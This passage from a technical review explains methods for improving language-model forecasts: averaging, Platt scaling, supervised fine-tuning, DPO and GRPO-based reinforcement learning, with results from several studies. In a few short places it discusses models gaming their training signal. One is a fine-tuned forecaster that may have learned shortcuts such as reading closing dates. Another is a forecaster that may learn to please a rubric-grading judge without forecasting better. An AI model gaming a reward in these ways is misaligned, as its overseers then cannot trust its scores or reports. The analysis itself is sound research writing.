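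Murphy tried a similar supervisor in early experiments on ForecastBench and found that it did worse than the mean, but gives no figures. The supervisor received the reasoning from each run without the probabilities and could run its own searches. Murphy does not mention keeping the mean when the supervisor was unsure, and if there was no such rule, that may explain the different result. The mean is the safer starting point, and a supervisor is worth adding only if it beats the mean on the user's own questions.

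### Correcting forecasts that hedge

Averaging does not remove a bias that all the runs share. Alur and colleagues found such a bias in OpenAI's o3, whose forecasts were too close to 50%. In one case, o3 was forecasting whether a swimmer's 14-year-old world record would stand for another month. It calculated from the record's age that the chance was above 99% for any given week, but then considered unlikely events and lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% "to hedge". Alur and colleagues suspect that this habit comes from training models to give replies that people prefer. Changing the prompt had little effect, so they turned to statistical methods.

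*Platt scaling* adjusts a finished forecast through its log-odds:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The numbers a and b normally come from fitting the formula to past forecasts and their outcomes. Alur and colleagues set b to zero, which leaves a forecast of 50% unchanged, and a to √3, or about 1.73. This raises the odds to the power 1.73. A forecast of 60% has odds of 1.5, which become 2.02, so the new forecast is 2.02 / 3.02, or about 67%. A forecast of 40% becomes 33%.

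The correction improved the score of the mean of ten forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. That gain of 0.0064 is larger than the gain from averaging and about 70% of the gain from search on the same questions. It came mostly from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%, where there is room to move the forecast and some reason to move it in one direction.

Alur and colleagues took √3 from an earlier theoretical paper, so they did not tune it to the test. Fitting the formula to other ForecastBench questions would have given almost the same score, 0.1071. Fitting it to Halawi and colleagues' older question set gave 0.1104, achieving a little over half the gain. So the right correction depends somewhat on the questions.

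The median forecast of *superforecasters*, people with an excellent forecasting record, also scored best with a scaling factor of about 1.72, so hedging by language models is probably not the whole explanation. An average of several forecasts tends to be too cautious when the forecasters know different things. If five people each have a different good reason to put an event at 70%, someone who knew all five reasons would give a higher probability.

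### When scaling makes forecasts worse

Scaling moves every forecast away from 50%, including those on the wrong side of it. If the model gives country X a 40% chance of an early election and the election happens, scaling the forecast to 33% raises the squared error from 0.36 to 0.45.

Scaling a forecast improves its expected Brier score if the event's true chance lies beyond the midpoint between the old forecast and the new one. This is because the expected score gets worse with the square of the distance between the forecast and the true chance, so the closer forecast has the better expected score. The table uses a scaling factor of √3.

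| Original forecast | Scaled forecast | Change in Brier score if the event happens | Change if it does not | Scaling helps if such events happen more often than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | −0.050 | +0.087 | 63% |
| 70% | 81% | −0.055 | +0.170 | 76% |
| 80% | 92% | −0.033 | +0.201 | 86% |
| 90% | 98% | −0.010 | +0.147 | 94% |

A well-calibrated model's forecasts always fall short of the thresholds in the last column, so scaling makes them worse. Some recent systems seem to be well calibrated already. The four models in the ForecastGym study were, on average, as well calibrated as the prediction market. Murphy found small gains from Platt scaling for Kimi K2.5 but no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 was overconfident when Goel and colleagues allowed it only one search per question, and a factor above 1 would make an overconfident model's forecasts noticeably worse.

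A single system can also be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. Murphy's forecaster tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a collection of economic data. Stretching or shrinking all forecasts by the same factor would therefore improve calibration on one source and worsen it on the other. Murphy's version of Platt scaling adds a separate shift for each source, which moves all of that source's forecasts up or down, but it does not stretch each source's forecasts by a different amount.

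The penalty for a wrong forecast after scaling also depends on the scoring rule. Scaling turns the 97% for the swimming record into 99.8%. If the record had fallen, the Brier score would have risen only from 0.94 to 0.995, but the Metaculus baseline score, which is logarithmic, would have dropped from about −406 to −769. Capping forecasts after scaling is therefore sensible when the score is logarithmic. Murphy's submission tool keeps them between 2% and 98%.

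The correction is specific to a combination of model, scaffold and question type. A user can fit the parameter a to the system's forecasts on resolved questions, check it on later ones, and refit it after changing the model, the number of runs or the way the scaffold combines them. If the best value of a on the later questions is close to 1, the forecasts are better left uncorrected.

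## Fine-tuning on examples

A recalibration formula can correct a model that hedges, but it cannot make the model search more often or weigh evidence better. Someone who can change the model's weights can instead train it on examples of the work they want. Fine-tuning has worked much better for changing a model's behaviour than for teaching it new facts.

### How supervised fine-tuning works

1. The trainer collects pairs of inputs and desired outputs, often hundreds or thousands of them. For forecasting, the input might be a question with news summaries, and the output a few paragraphs of reasoning that end in a probability.
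2. The model processes an input followed by its desired output, and gives a probability to each token of that output in turn.
3. The training program turns those probabilities into a *loss*, a number that is high when the desired tokens had low probabilities.
4. It changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. It repeats this for the other examples. One pass through all of them is an *epoch*, and training usually takes several.

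For an input x and a desired output of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the loss is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ is the weights. Suppose the next desired token is "coalition" and the model gives it a probability of 20%. That token adds −ln 0.2 = 1.61 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 80%, it adds only 0.22.

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the exact tokens in the example, which is awkward for forecasting. If the example ends in 35%, the loss is the same whether the model's most likely alternative is 36% or 95%.

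Updating every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory. LoRA avoids this by leaving each original weight matrix W fixed and adding a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

Training changes only B and A, two thin matrices, and α sets the size of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, B and A together contain 131,072, or 128 times fewer. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, LoRA typically cuts the number of trained weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000, with a small loss in quality. A variant called QLoRA also stores the fixed weights in 4 bits each, so a model with 65 billion weights takes up about 33 gigabytes instead of 130 and can be fine-tuned on a single graphics processor.

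### Training on preferences

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) learns from comparisons instead of model answers. Each example has a prompt, a better reply and a worse one. Training makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one, using the loss

loss = −ln σ( β × (Δ_better − Δ_worse) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and Δ is the change in a reply's log-probability since training began. Before training, Δ is zero for both replies and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training raises the better reply's log-probability by 2 and lowers the worse one's by 3, the loss falls to 0.47 when β is 0.1. A larger β makes the loss level off sooner, which keeps the model closer to its original behaviour.

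Neither reply has to be good, as long as one is better than the other. This suits forecasting, because two forecasts are easy to rank once the outcome is known.

### Teaching a model new facts

In *RAG vs Fine-tuning*, a case study on agriculture, Balaguer, Benara and colleagues (2024) described retrieval and fine-tuning as two common ways to add specialist data to a model, with pros and cons that were not well understood. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) made one of the clearest early comparisons in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* They wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States from August to November 2023, which took place after their three small models had been trained. They trained some versions of each model further on the Wikipedia text behind the questions and let others retrieve passages from it. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

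| Model | No help | Retrieval | Trained on the text | Trained on the text and ten paraphrases | Paraphrase training plus retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 82.6 |

Retrieval raised scores by 23 to 42 points. Training on the text raised them by at most 6 points and lowered Llama 2's score. Adding paraphrases to the training text helped, probably because a well-known fact appears in pretraining data in many wordings, while a new one may appear in a single article. All three models scored highest with retrieval and their original weights, so training also made them worse at using retrieved passages.

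A model that learns a fact in one form may be unable to use it in another. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on descriptions of invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of the film *A Journey Through Time*. For one group of celebrities, the name always came before the description. For another group, the training data included both orders. When the model was given descriptions from the first group and asked to choose among four names, its accuracy was near zero, far below guessing, because it always chose names that had come after a description in training. With the whole dataset in its context, the same model was nearly perfect.

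For country X, a model trained on "The Agrarian Party left the government" might therefore fail to name the party when someone asks who left. Adding inferences that a model made in context, such as rephrasings and reversals, to the training set closed most of the gap between the trained model and one with the facts in its context, and the trained model sometimes did better. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model also learned some reversals when the facts belonged to a connected body of knowledge, such as a classification of animals. The main experiments used one model and mostly nonsense words, so the gap for real news could be larger or smaller.

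### A result that favours fine-tuning

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* that fine-tuning could beat retrieval. They tested small models on questions that combine several facts about events in 2024. Mistral 7B scored 27.6% with no help, 32.0% after training on the text, 65.4% with retrieval, and 81.3% after training on questions with their answers. The order was the same for the two other models.

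This evidence is weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues cut the event descriptions into 200-token passages and had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each write two questions about every passage. They trained on DeepSeek-R1's questions and tested on GPT-4's. The test questions were new, but the training set probably contained questions and answers about the same passages.

The fine-tuned models also had an added output layer that scored each option, while the others had to predict the letter of the answer. Multiple-choice questions written by language models may have patterns that give away the right option, and training could have taught the models to spot them. A simple check would be to train on questions about events from January to June and test on questions about July to December. Any gain on the later events would come from skill at the test, since the model would not have trained on those facts.

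If the gain did come from facts, someone who can write questions about every passage can teach a small model a fixed collection of documents. This is not much use for the election question, because the coalition talks may change every few days, and adding a new article to a search index requires no training.

### What new facts do to old ones

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it worse at recalling old ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first tested which facts Google's PaLM 2-S could already recall. They asked it each question with ten different prompts and sampled many answers. They classified a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly, and as highly known if its most likely answer was correct with every prompt.

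They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of facts and tested it on other questions. The table shows its accuracy on highly known facts that were not in the training data. Short training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, while long training ran for 50 epochs.

| Training examples | After short training | After long training |
|---|---|---|
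| Only facts the model sometimes got right | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| A natural mixture of known and unknown facts | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Only unknown facts | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Short training did little harm because the model had not yet learned most of the unknown facts. Removing the unknown examples did not lower accuracy after short training and prevented most of the damage after long training. Fine-tuning a model to answer factual questions is therefore safest with examples it can already sometimes answer.

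Part of the reason may be that training makes the new answers more likely everywhere. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews later work in which newly learned names became more probable even in unrelated contexts. Similarly, the trained model in the celebrity experiment kept choosing the names it had learned to give as answers.

Fine-tuning can support retrieval by teaching a model how to find or use passages. In *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) trained the model that finds documents and the model that writes the answer separately, together or in two phases. All the strategies improved answers by about the same amount, so the choice depends mostly on how much computation each needs and whether the training data identify the right documents. The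 facts stay in the documents, where they are easy to update.

### Imitating forecasts that beat the crowd

Forecasting shows how much fine-tuning can improve a model's behaviour. Halawi and colleagues started with 3,762 questions that had closed before June 2023. For each question and forecast date, they combined two sets of articles, four prompts and two models to get 16 forecasts with written reasoning. They kept the 13,253 of the 73,632 forecasts that met their conditions, including a better Brier score than the human crowd's.

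Choosing forecasts by their outcomes favours overconfidence. Suppose the crowd gives an event 60% and it happens. Forecasts of 70% and 99% both score better than the crowd's, and the 99% forecast scores best even if it was reckless. Halawi and colleagues therefore discarded forecasts more than 15 points from the crowd's, and averaged the rest with the crowd's forecast to make the training targets. This drops the 99% forecast and turns the 70% forecast into a target of 65%. No target can be more than 7.5 points from the crowd's forecast, so the model mostly learned reasoning that leads to roughly the crowd's answer.

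They trained GPT-4-0613 on the 6,000 most recent examples, leaving the prompt's step-by-step instructions out of the input so that the model would learn to reason that way without them. They also trained GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, on all 13,253 examples. The untuned model was GPT-4-1106-Preview, a newer version of GPT-4. The test used 914 later questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
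|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4, untuned, no news | 0.206 |
| Newer GPT-4, untuned, with news | 0.186 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned, with news | 0.183 |
| Older GPT-4, fine-tuned, with news | 0.182 |
| Older GPT-4, fine-tuned, averaged with newer GPT-4, untuned | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |

News improved the score by 0.020 and fine-tuning by 0.007. Nearly half of the 0.007 came from averaging two different models, because the fine-tuned GPT-4 alone improved on the newer GPT-4 by only 0.004. Each score has a standard error of about 0.002, so the order of the middle rows could easily change on other questions. Still, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did about as well as an untuned GPT-4.

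### Ranking a model's own forecasts

Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, used DPO and needed no crowd forecasts. They had two models with 14 billion weights, Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, each write two forecasts with reasoning for questions from Polymarket. In each pair, the forecast closer to the outcome counted as the better reply. The training set had 9,427 pairs from questions that closed between July and mid-December 2024, and the test set had 2,300 questions that closed over the following Christmas and January.

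They also trained a control version of each model on the same pairs, with the better and worse labels assigned at random. This distinguishes between the effect of learning from outcomes and any effect of training on more text about the news.

| Model | Original | Random-label control | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

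These Brier scores are about 7% to 10% better than those of the original models. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 0.196 without fine-tuning. A third of Phi-4's gain also appeared in the control. Turtel and colleagues attribute this to Phi-4's earlier knowledge cutoff, which left it more to learn from the articles.

The fine-tuned models made bolder forecasts. DeepSeek-R1's share of very good forecasts (a Brier score below 0.05) rose from 23% to 33%, and its share of very bad ones (above 0.5) rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. The ranking method encourages this. If an event has a 10% chance of happening, a forecast of 8% is better than one of 4%, but the 4% forecast ranks higher the nine times in ten that the event doesn't happen. A Brier score offsets this with a larger penalty for the 4% forecast when the event does happen, but a ranking discards the size of the errors.

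Bolder forecasts help a model that hedges, so a recalibration formula might produce part of the gain without training. Turtel and colleagues did not compare their models with recalibrated versions of the originals.

The control also can't rule out two shortcuts, because random labels hide them. If most training questions ended in "no", the model could learn to lower all its forecasts. It could also have learned to answer "yes" if the prompt showed a scheduled closing date many months away. The articles came from 14 days before each question was settled, and a question such as "Will this happen by June?" is settled early only if the event happens. Halawi and colleagues avoided choosing dates this way for that reason. Testing with reversed questions would reveal the first shortcut, and choosing forecast dates without regard to the outcome would remove the second.

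### Imitating a larger model's research

An agent also has to learn when and how to search. *Forecast-Dojo* tested whether a small model can learn this by copying a larger one. Qwen3-235B researched 1,028 past events, each at several dates, and the smaller Qwen3-30B trained for three epochs on the full records of this research, including the searches.

On 230 later events, the small model's multi-class Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749, and its most probable answer was right 42.8% of the time, up from 34.8%. It also used its tools 3.7 times per forecast, up from 1.4. This is by far the largest gain from fine-tuning described here, but the model started out worse than a forecaster who gives every answer equal probability, which scores 0.771. On yes/no questions, the fine-tuned model scored 0.539, still worse than the 0.50 of a forecaster who always says 50%.

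Selecting good records to copy is easier in numerical forecasting, because a forecast of many numbers is harder to get right by luck than a forecast of one yes/no event. *Learning Agentic Time Series Forecasting via Trajectory Distillation and Memory-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that keeps a larger model's 120 most accurate records for each of ten datasets and trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them before reinforcement learning. But ranking records by raw error may favour periods that were easy to predict, which teach the small model less.

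### How the gains fail

Fine-tuning improves a model most on the kinds of example it was trained on. Gekhman and colleagues estimated that fitting a full training set of facts the model already knew added 7.3 percentage points to its accuracy on the same kinds of question, but 3.2 points on other kinds. Similarly, a forecasting model trained on Polymarket questions about sports and elections may improve much less on central-bank decisions. The test questions for a fine-tuned model should therefore include the unusual cases that will come up in use.

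Training on a new task can erase a model's earlier abilities, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Ovadia and colleagues' fine-tuned models lost some of their ability to use retrieved passages, and a test of only the new facts would not have shown this. *FineTuneBench* (2024), a comparison of companies' fine-tuning services, cites research on the risk that fine-tuning will undo a model's safety training. A lower learning rate, which makes each change to the weights smaller, can reduce forgetting. Users should also rerun the original model's tests after training.

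**Memorized answers.** Halawi and colleagues' training questions went back years, and the models that wrote the reasoning probably remembered some of the outcomes. A forecast that beat the crowd may therefore have started from a remembered outcome and found arguments for it, and a model trained on it learns unjustified confidence. *Forecast-Dojo* avoids most of this by training only on events from August 2025 onwards, after the release of the small model. Fine-tuning also moves a model's knowledge cutoff to the date of its newest training text, so test questions must come from after that date.

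**Newer models.** All 12 larger models that *Forecast-Dojo* tested with search tools beat the fine-tuned Qwen3-30B without being fine-tuned themselves, scoring between 0.554 and 0.699. Five also beat it without tools. Fine-tuning a small model makes sense if the model has to be small, for example because it runs on a company's own computers. Otherwise, the first comparison should be with the best untuned model available.

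### Which models a customer can fine-tune

Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, as the forecasting projects of 2025 and 2026 did with Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Customers can fine-tune a closed model only through the company's own service, which may not include its best model. Halawi and colleagues wanted to train GPT-4-1106-Preview, but OpenAI did not offer it for fine-tuning, so they used GPT-4-0613, whose knowledge ended about two years earlier. Companies can add or withdraw models at any time, so it is worth checking the current list before collecting thousands of examples.

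An open model chosen for fine-tuning can start out worse than the best closed model. In *Forecast-Dojo*, the best open model with search tools scored 0.625 and the best closed one 0.554, so fine-tuning would have to lower the open model's score by 0.071 to match the closed one. Halawi and colleagues compromised by averaging the forecasts of a newer, untuned model with those of an older, fine-tuned one, and the average scored better than either model alone.

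## Reinforcement learning on real outcomes

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (RL) needs no good forecasts to imitate, only questions with known answers.

### GRPO on one question

Suppose 1 June 2027 has passed and everyone knows whether country X held an early election. A trainer can now use that question on a model whose own training data end in June 2026. GRPO, the usual method, has four steps:

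1. The model gets the question as it stood in mid-December 2026 and answers it several times, usually between 4 and 32. The attempts differ in their searches, their reasoning and their final probabilities.
2. A program scores each attempt with the negative Brier score, −(forecast − outcome)². The minus sign turns a low Brier score into a high reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The result is the attempt's *advantage*.
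4. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. A larger advantage brings a larger change.

Here are four attempts at the question about X, which have an average reward of −0.30 under either outcome:

| Forecast | Reward if there is an election | Advantage | Reward if there is none | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.64 | −0.34 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
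| 40% | −0.36 | −0.06 | −0.16 | +0.14 |
| 60% | −0.16 | +0.14 | −0.36 | −0.06 |
| 80% | −0.04 | +0.26 | −0.64 | −0.34 |

The update covers everything the model wrote, including its search queries, but not the articles it read, so a single final score can improve how it searches. Subtracting the attempts' average score also keeps surprising outcomes from dominating the update. After a surprise, every attempt scores badly, and the update depends only on which attempts were less wrong than the others.

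### A single outcome is a noisy signal

Suppose the evidence in mid-December justified a forecast of exactly 50%. The attempts at 40% and 60% were then the best of the four, each with an advantage of +0.04 averaged over both outcomes, compared with −0.04 for the attempts at 20% and 80%. But the largest boost, an advantage of +0.26, goes to the 80% forecast if there is an election and to the 20% forecast if there isn't.

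A model can learn the right lesson only over many questions. If 50% is the correct forecast, it beats a forecast of 60% by 0.01 on average, but on any one question it does either 0.09 worse or 0.11 better. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 780 such questions, by the sample-size formula used for comparing prompts. Mathematics problems don't have this difficulty, because a wrong answer is wrong every time.

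Chandak and colleagues see this as a reason to avoid relying on yes/no questions. A model that reasons badly still has about an even chance of answering correctly, and when it does, training reinforces the bad reasoning. They trained mostly on open-ended questions instead, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date, which are much harder to get right by luck. But training only on open-ended questions did not improve the model's forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus, so their final training set also included 2,000 of those.

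### Why dividing by the standard deviation distorts forecasts

After subtracting the group's average, the original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps the updates at a similar size from one question to the next, which helps on mathematics and programming problems. But *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) showed that this division pushes a model towards overconfidence on yes/no forecasts.

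In this example, an event has a true chance of 20%, and three attempts forecast 10%, 20% and 30%. The last two columns give the average advantage over many such events.

| Forecast | Advantage if it does not happen (80% of the time) | Advantage if it happens (20%) | Average, no division | Average, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.037 | −0.163 | −0.003 | +0.64 |
| 20% | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.17 |
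| 30% | −0.043 | +0.157 | −0.003 | −0.81 |

Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes training reinforce the 10% forecast by far the most, whereas the correct forecast does best without the division. The 10% forecast gains a little each time the event doesn't happen and loses a lot in the rare cases when it does. The rewards are about four times as spread out when the event happens (a standard deviation of 0.131 against 0.033), so the division shrinks the rare large loss about four times as much as the frequent small gain.

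Ye and colleagues extend this result to questions with several possible answers. The first part of their Proposition 2 shows that subtracting the average is harmless. The attempts in a group share an outcome but are otherwise independent, so the other attempts' scores don't depend on what this one forecast, and subtracting them doesn't favour one forecast over another. Each attempt also contributes to the average, which only shrinks the expected update slightly, to 15/16 of its size in a group of 16.

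The second part shows that the division makes the model aim at the wrong probabilities. For each possible answer k, the new target is

target(k) ∝ q(k) / σ(k)

where q(k) is the right probability given the evidence, and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the rewards if k turns out to be the answer. (The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 100%.) In the example, the odds of the event fall from 0.25 to about 0.06, so the target drops from 20% to 6%. As the model's forecasts move towards 6%, the ratio between the two standard deviations rises from about 4 to about 16, and the target drops again, to about 1.5%.

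The target stays correct only if the rewards have the same spread for every answer. With more than two answers, the division can also flatten the forecasts or move probability from one answer to another. The proof assumes large groups and the same evidence for every attempt, but in real training the model often finds different articles on different attempts at the same question.

To test the effect directly, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, using first the Brier score and then the logarithmic score as the reward. The table shows the multi-class Brier score (lower is better) after 39 training steps and how many of 3,188 forecasts were unusable, for example because their format was wrong.

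| Reward in training | Score with division | Score without | Unusable with division | Unusable without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division was worse than no training. Unusable forecasts receive the worst possible score, 2, and probably account for about half of the gap in the first row. In the second row they were about equally rare in both versions, and the gap was just as large. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often the model's most likely answer was right, so the harm was in the probabilities the model assigned.

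### How much RL has added

Four projects have clearly succeeded with RL on outcomes, and all of their final methods leave out the division. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion weights, having earlier used DPO to train models on ranked pairs of forecasts. Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster, which has 8 billion weights, on questions made from news. The forecasting company Mantic describes its work on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines Lab. The fourth project is AlphaBet.

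| Source | Model | Training questions | Before | After | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 10,000 from Polymarket and about 100,000 generated | 0.215 | 0.192 | Brier, lower is better |
| Thinking Machines Lab | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 generated | 38.6 | 45.8 | Metaculus baseline, higher is better |
| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events from Polymarket | 0.731 | 0.626 | Multi-class Brier, lower is better |

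The scales and test questions differ, so the rows show only that each model improved.

Turtel and colleagues also tried ReMax, an RL method that compares each attempt with a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group's average. The average of seven forecasts from that model scored 0.190. Both trained models were at least as accurate as OpenAI's much larger o1 (0.202), but much less accurate than the Polymarket price (0.151). Their forecasts may still have contained information that the market price didn't reflect. In a simulation of bets on markets priced between 40% and 60%, the ReMax model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied.

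Mantic's model started below all the leading models in its comparison and ended slightly above the best of them, Gemini 3 Pro. Always forecasting 18.8%, the share of "yes" answers in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

Mantic's result is less certain because the model trained on the outcomes of events that happened after the test period. The test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, while the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025. RL adjusts the weights using what the model writes, not the articles in its prompt, so the model probably learned few specific facts this way. It could still have learned which way events tended to go in 2025. A cleaner test would use only questions from 2026.

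On 302 open-ended questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the same family, but less accurate than several other models. Its calibration also improved on tests unrelated to forecasting, including factual questions and PhD-level science.

AlphaBet's gain was large, but the test had only 230 events. The 95% intervals were 0.685 to 0.777 before training and 0.574 to 0.677 after.

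Recalibration alone might produce part of such gains, and Xu and colleagues call for a comparison between RL and recalibration with the same model, data and computing budget. AlphaBet's results suggest that RL does more. Its most likely answer was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%, and a formula that rescales all the probabilities in the same way can't change which answer is most likely.

### Training works better with good evidence

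Mantic's experiment is the clearest test of how RL and context interact. Before training, search agents researched every question, and Mantic put their findings in the prompt. The model could also use a tool to describe when an event might happen as a weighted mix of scenarios. For an election in country X, one scenario might be a vote in March after coalition talks collapse, and another might be a repaired coalition and no vote until 2029. The tool then calculates the probability of an election before the question's deadline.

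Training raised the model's score by 7 points when it had the research and the tool. Without them, training added only 3 points, and the model never reached the score that the untrained model had with them. Anyone who can make only one of the two improvements should therefore start with the research. In the AlphaBet swap test, too, having articles rather than none improved the score more than training did.

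A likely reason for the larger gain is that a model without news can learn only general lessons, such as how often governments fall early and how far to trust its first guess, while a model with news can also learn how much a coalition walkout should move a forecast. Mantic's comparison removed the research and the tool together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

Ye and colleagues let GLM-4.5-Air do its own searching during training. For comparison, they trained another copy with OpenForecaster's method, which fixes the articles in advance. When later given search tools, that copy made 8.3 calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Training on preselected articles seems to have reduced its tendency to search for more evidence.

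AlphaBet also forecast each training event on several dates, about four on average, all scored against the eventual outcome. A version trained on the same events with one date each scored 0.668, or about 60% of the full gain. The extra dates improved the score by 0.072 on forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed, but by only 0.017 on those made in the last three days.

Extra forecast dates for the same event give the model practice with limited early evidence. They do not make the outcome less noisy, since one surprise affects every forecast of that event. The single-date version had 1,028 training tasks instead of 3,965, with the same number of attempts per step. It therefore probably repeated each task more often, which may also have hurt its performance.

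A notebook that carried the model's beliefs from one date to the next did not help (0.630 against 0.626). Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because the reward for each date covers only that date's forecast, so the model gets no reward for a note written in March that improves a forecast in April.

### A different kind of forecaster

Training can make a model a useful addition to an average of forecasts even when the other models are equally accurate. Mantic looked for the best average of five forecasts from a range of models. The best mix had two forecasts from its trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar forecasts, so averaging them gained little. The trained model was about as accurate as they were but made different errors, and dropping it lowered the score more than dropping any other model except Grok 4. Mantic appears to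 have chosen the mix on the test questions, so the weights may partly reflect luck.

### Outcomes or market prices

Training on outcomes has not always worked. In the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained small Qwen models on closed questions from Manifold and Metaculus and gave them a tool for reading old versions of Wikipedia pages. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy concluded that final outcomes were too noisy for training at that scale.

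A simulation seemed to support this. Levy took arithmetic word problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on them in three ways:

- **Exact answers.** The closer the model's answer was to the right number, the higher the reward. After training, it answered about 75% of the problems correctly.
- **Coin flips.** The program treated the right number as a probability, flipped a weighted coin, and scored the model against the result, 0 or 100. It averaged about 65%.
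- **Format only.** The model earned a reward just for laying out its answer properly. It reached about 67.5%.

Levy describes the coin flips as actively harmful. Results with them varied by about 2.5 points between runs, so the gap from the format-only version could be chance, but the model clearly learned far less from them than from exact answers. The training set had only 512 problems, which is few for such a noisy signal.

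Levy then used the price on Polymarket as the target, treating it as an estimate of the event's true probability. The models trained on the 512 most heavily traded markets, with a short news summary for each. The score was the *negative cross-entropy* against the market price, which is higher when the forecast is closer to the price. The model with 1.5 billion weights improved from −1.66 to −0.42, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored −0.62. But with longer summaries, Claude improved more than the small models did.

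These two results don't settle the dispute. The price-trained models had news summaries and the outcome-trained ones had old Wikipedia pages, so they differed in evidence as well as training target. The score also measured agreement with traders, which the price-trained models were trained for, rather than whether the forecasts came true.

In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that all the experiments kept the division by the standard deviation and that this weakens the outcome-based results. The division probably isn't the whole explanation, because in the other studies it produced extreme forecasts, not 50% for everything. The models may have found too little in Wikipedia to tell the questions apart, which would make 50% a sensible answer to all of them if about half the events happen.

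Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, explain when market prices or outcomes should work better as a training signal. For a rare kind of event, a market price is usually much closer to the true probability than an outcome, which can only be 0 or 1. With many similar events, the luck in the outcomes averages out, while any error shared by the prices remains. For example, if events of one kind have a true chance of about 50% and their prices are always five points too high, outcomes become the better guide after about 100 events, because the average of N outcomes is typically off by 50/√N points.

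Prices also exist only for events that people trade, and a model trained just to match the market will have difficulty beating it. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest combining the signals, for example by rewarding accuracy on outcomes and penalizing forecasts far from the price. None of these studies has trained the same model on the same questions and evidence with each signal. Four projects succeeded with outcomes, and each had at least a thousand events, so outcomes seem a reasonable default when there are enough of them.

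Some researchers collect outcomes as they happen. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, search the web and forecast about 500 events each evening that were due to be decided the next day. Because the events were still undecided, the answers could not leak. The following evening, a program looked up the results and updated the weights. It discarded about 36% of the questions because their results were not available in time. The models improved over eight days of training, but they could visit prediction-market sites, so some of the gain may have come from learning to look up prices.

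*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a third signal, which does not depend on outcomes. A separate model, GLM-5.2, grades each segment of the forecaster's research against a rubric, so the forecaster gets feedback on every stage of its work instead of one number at the end. However, the forecaster may learn to produce research that scores well with the judge, whether or not it leads to better forecasts.

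### How training goes wrong

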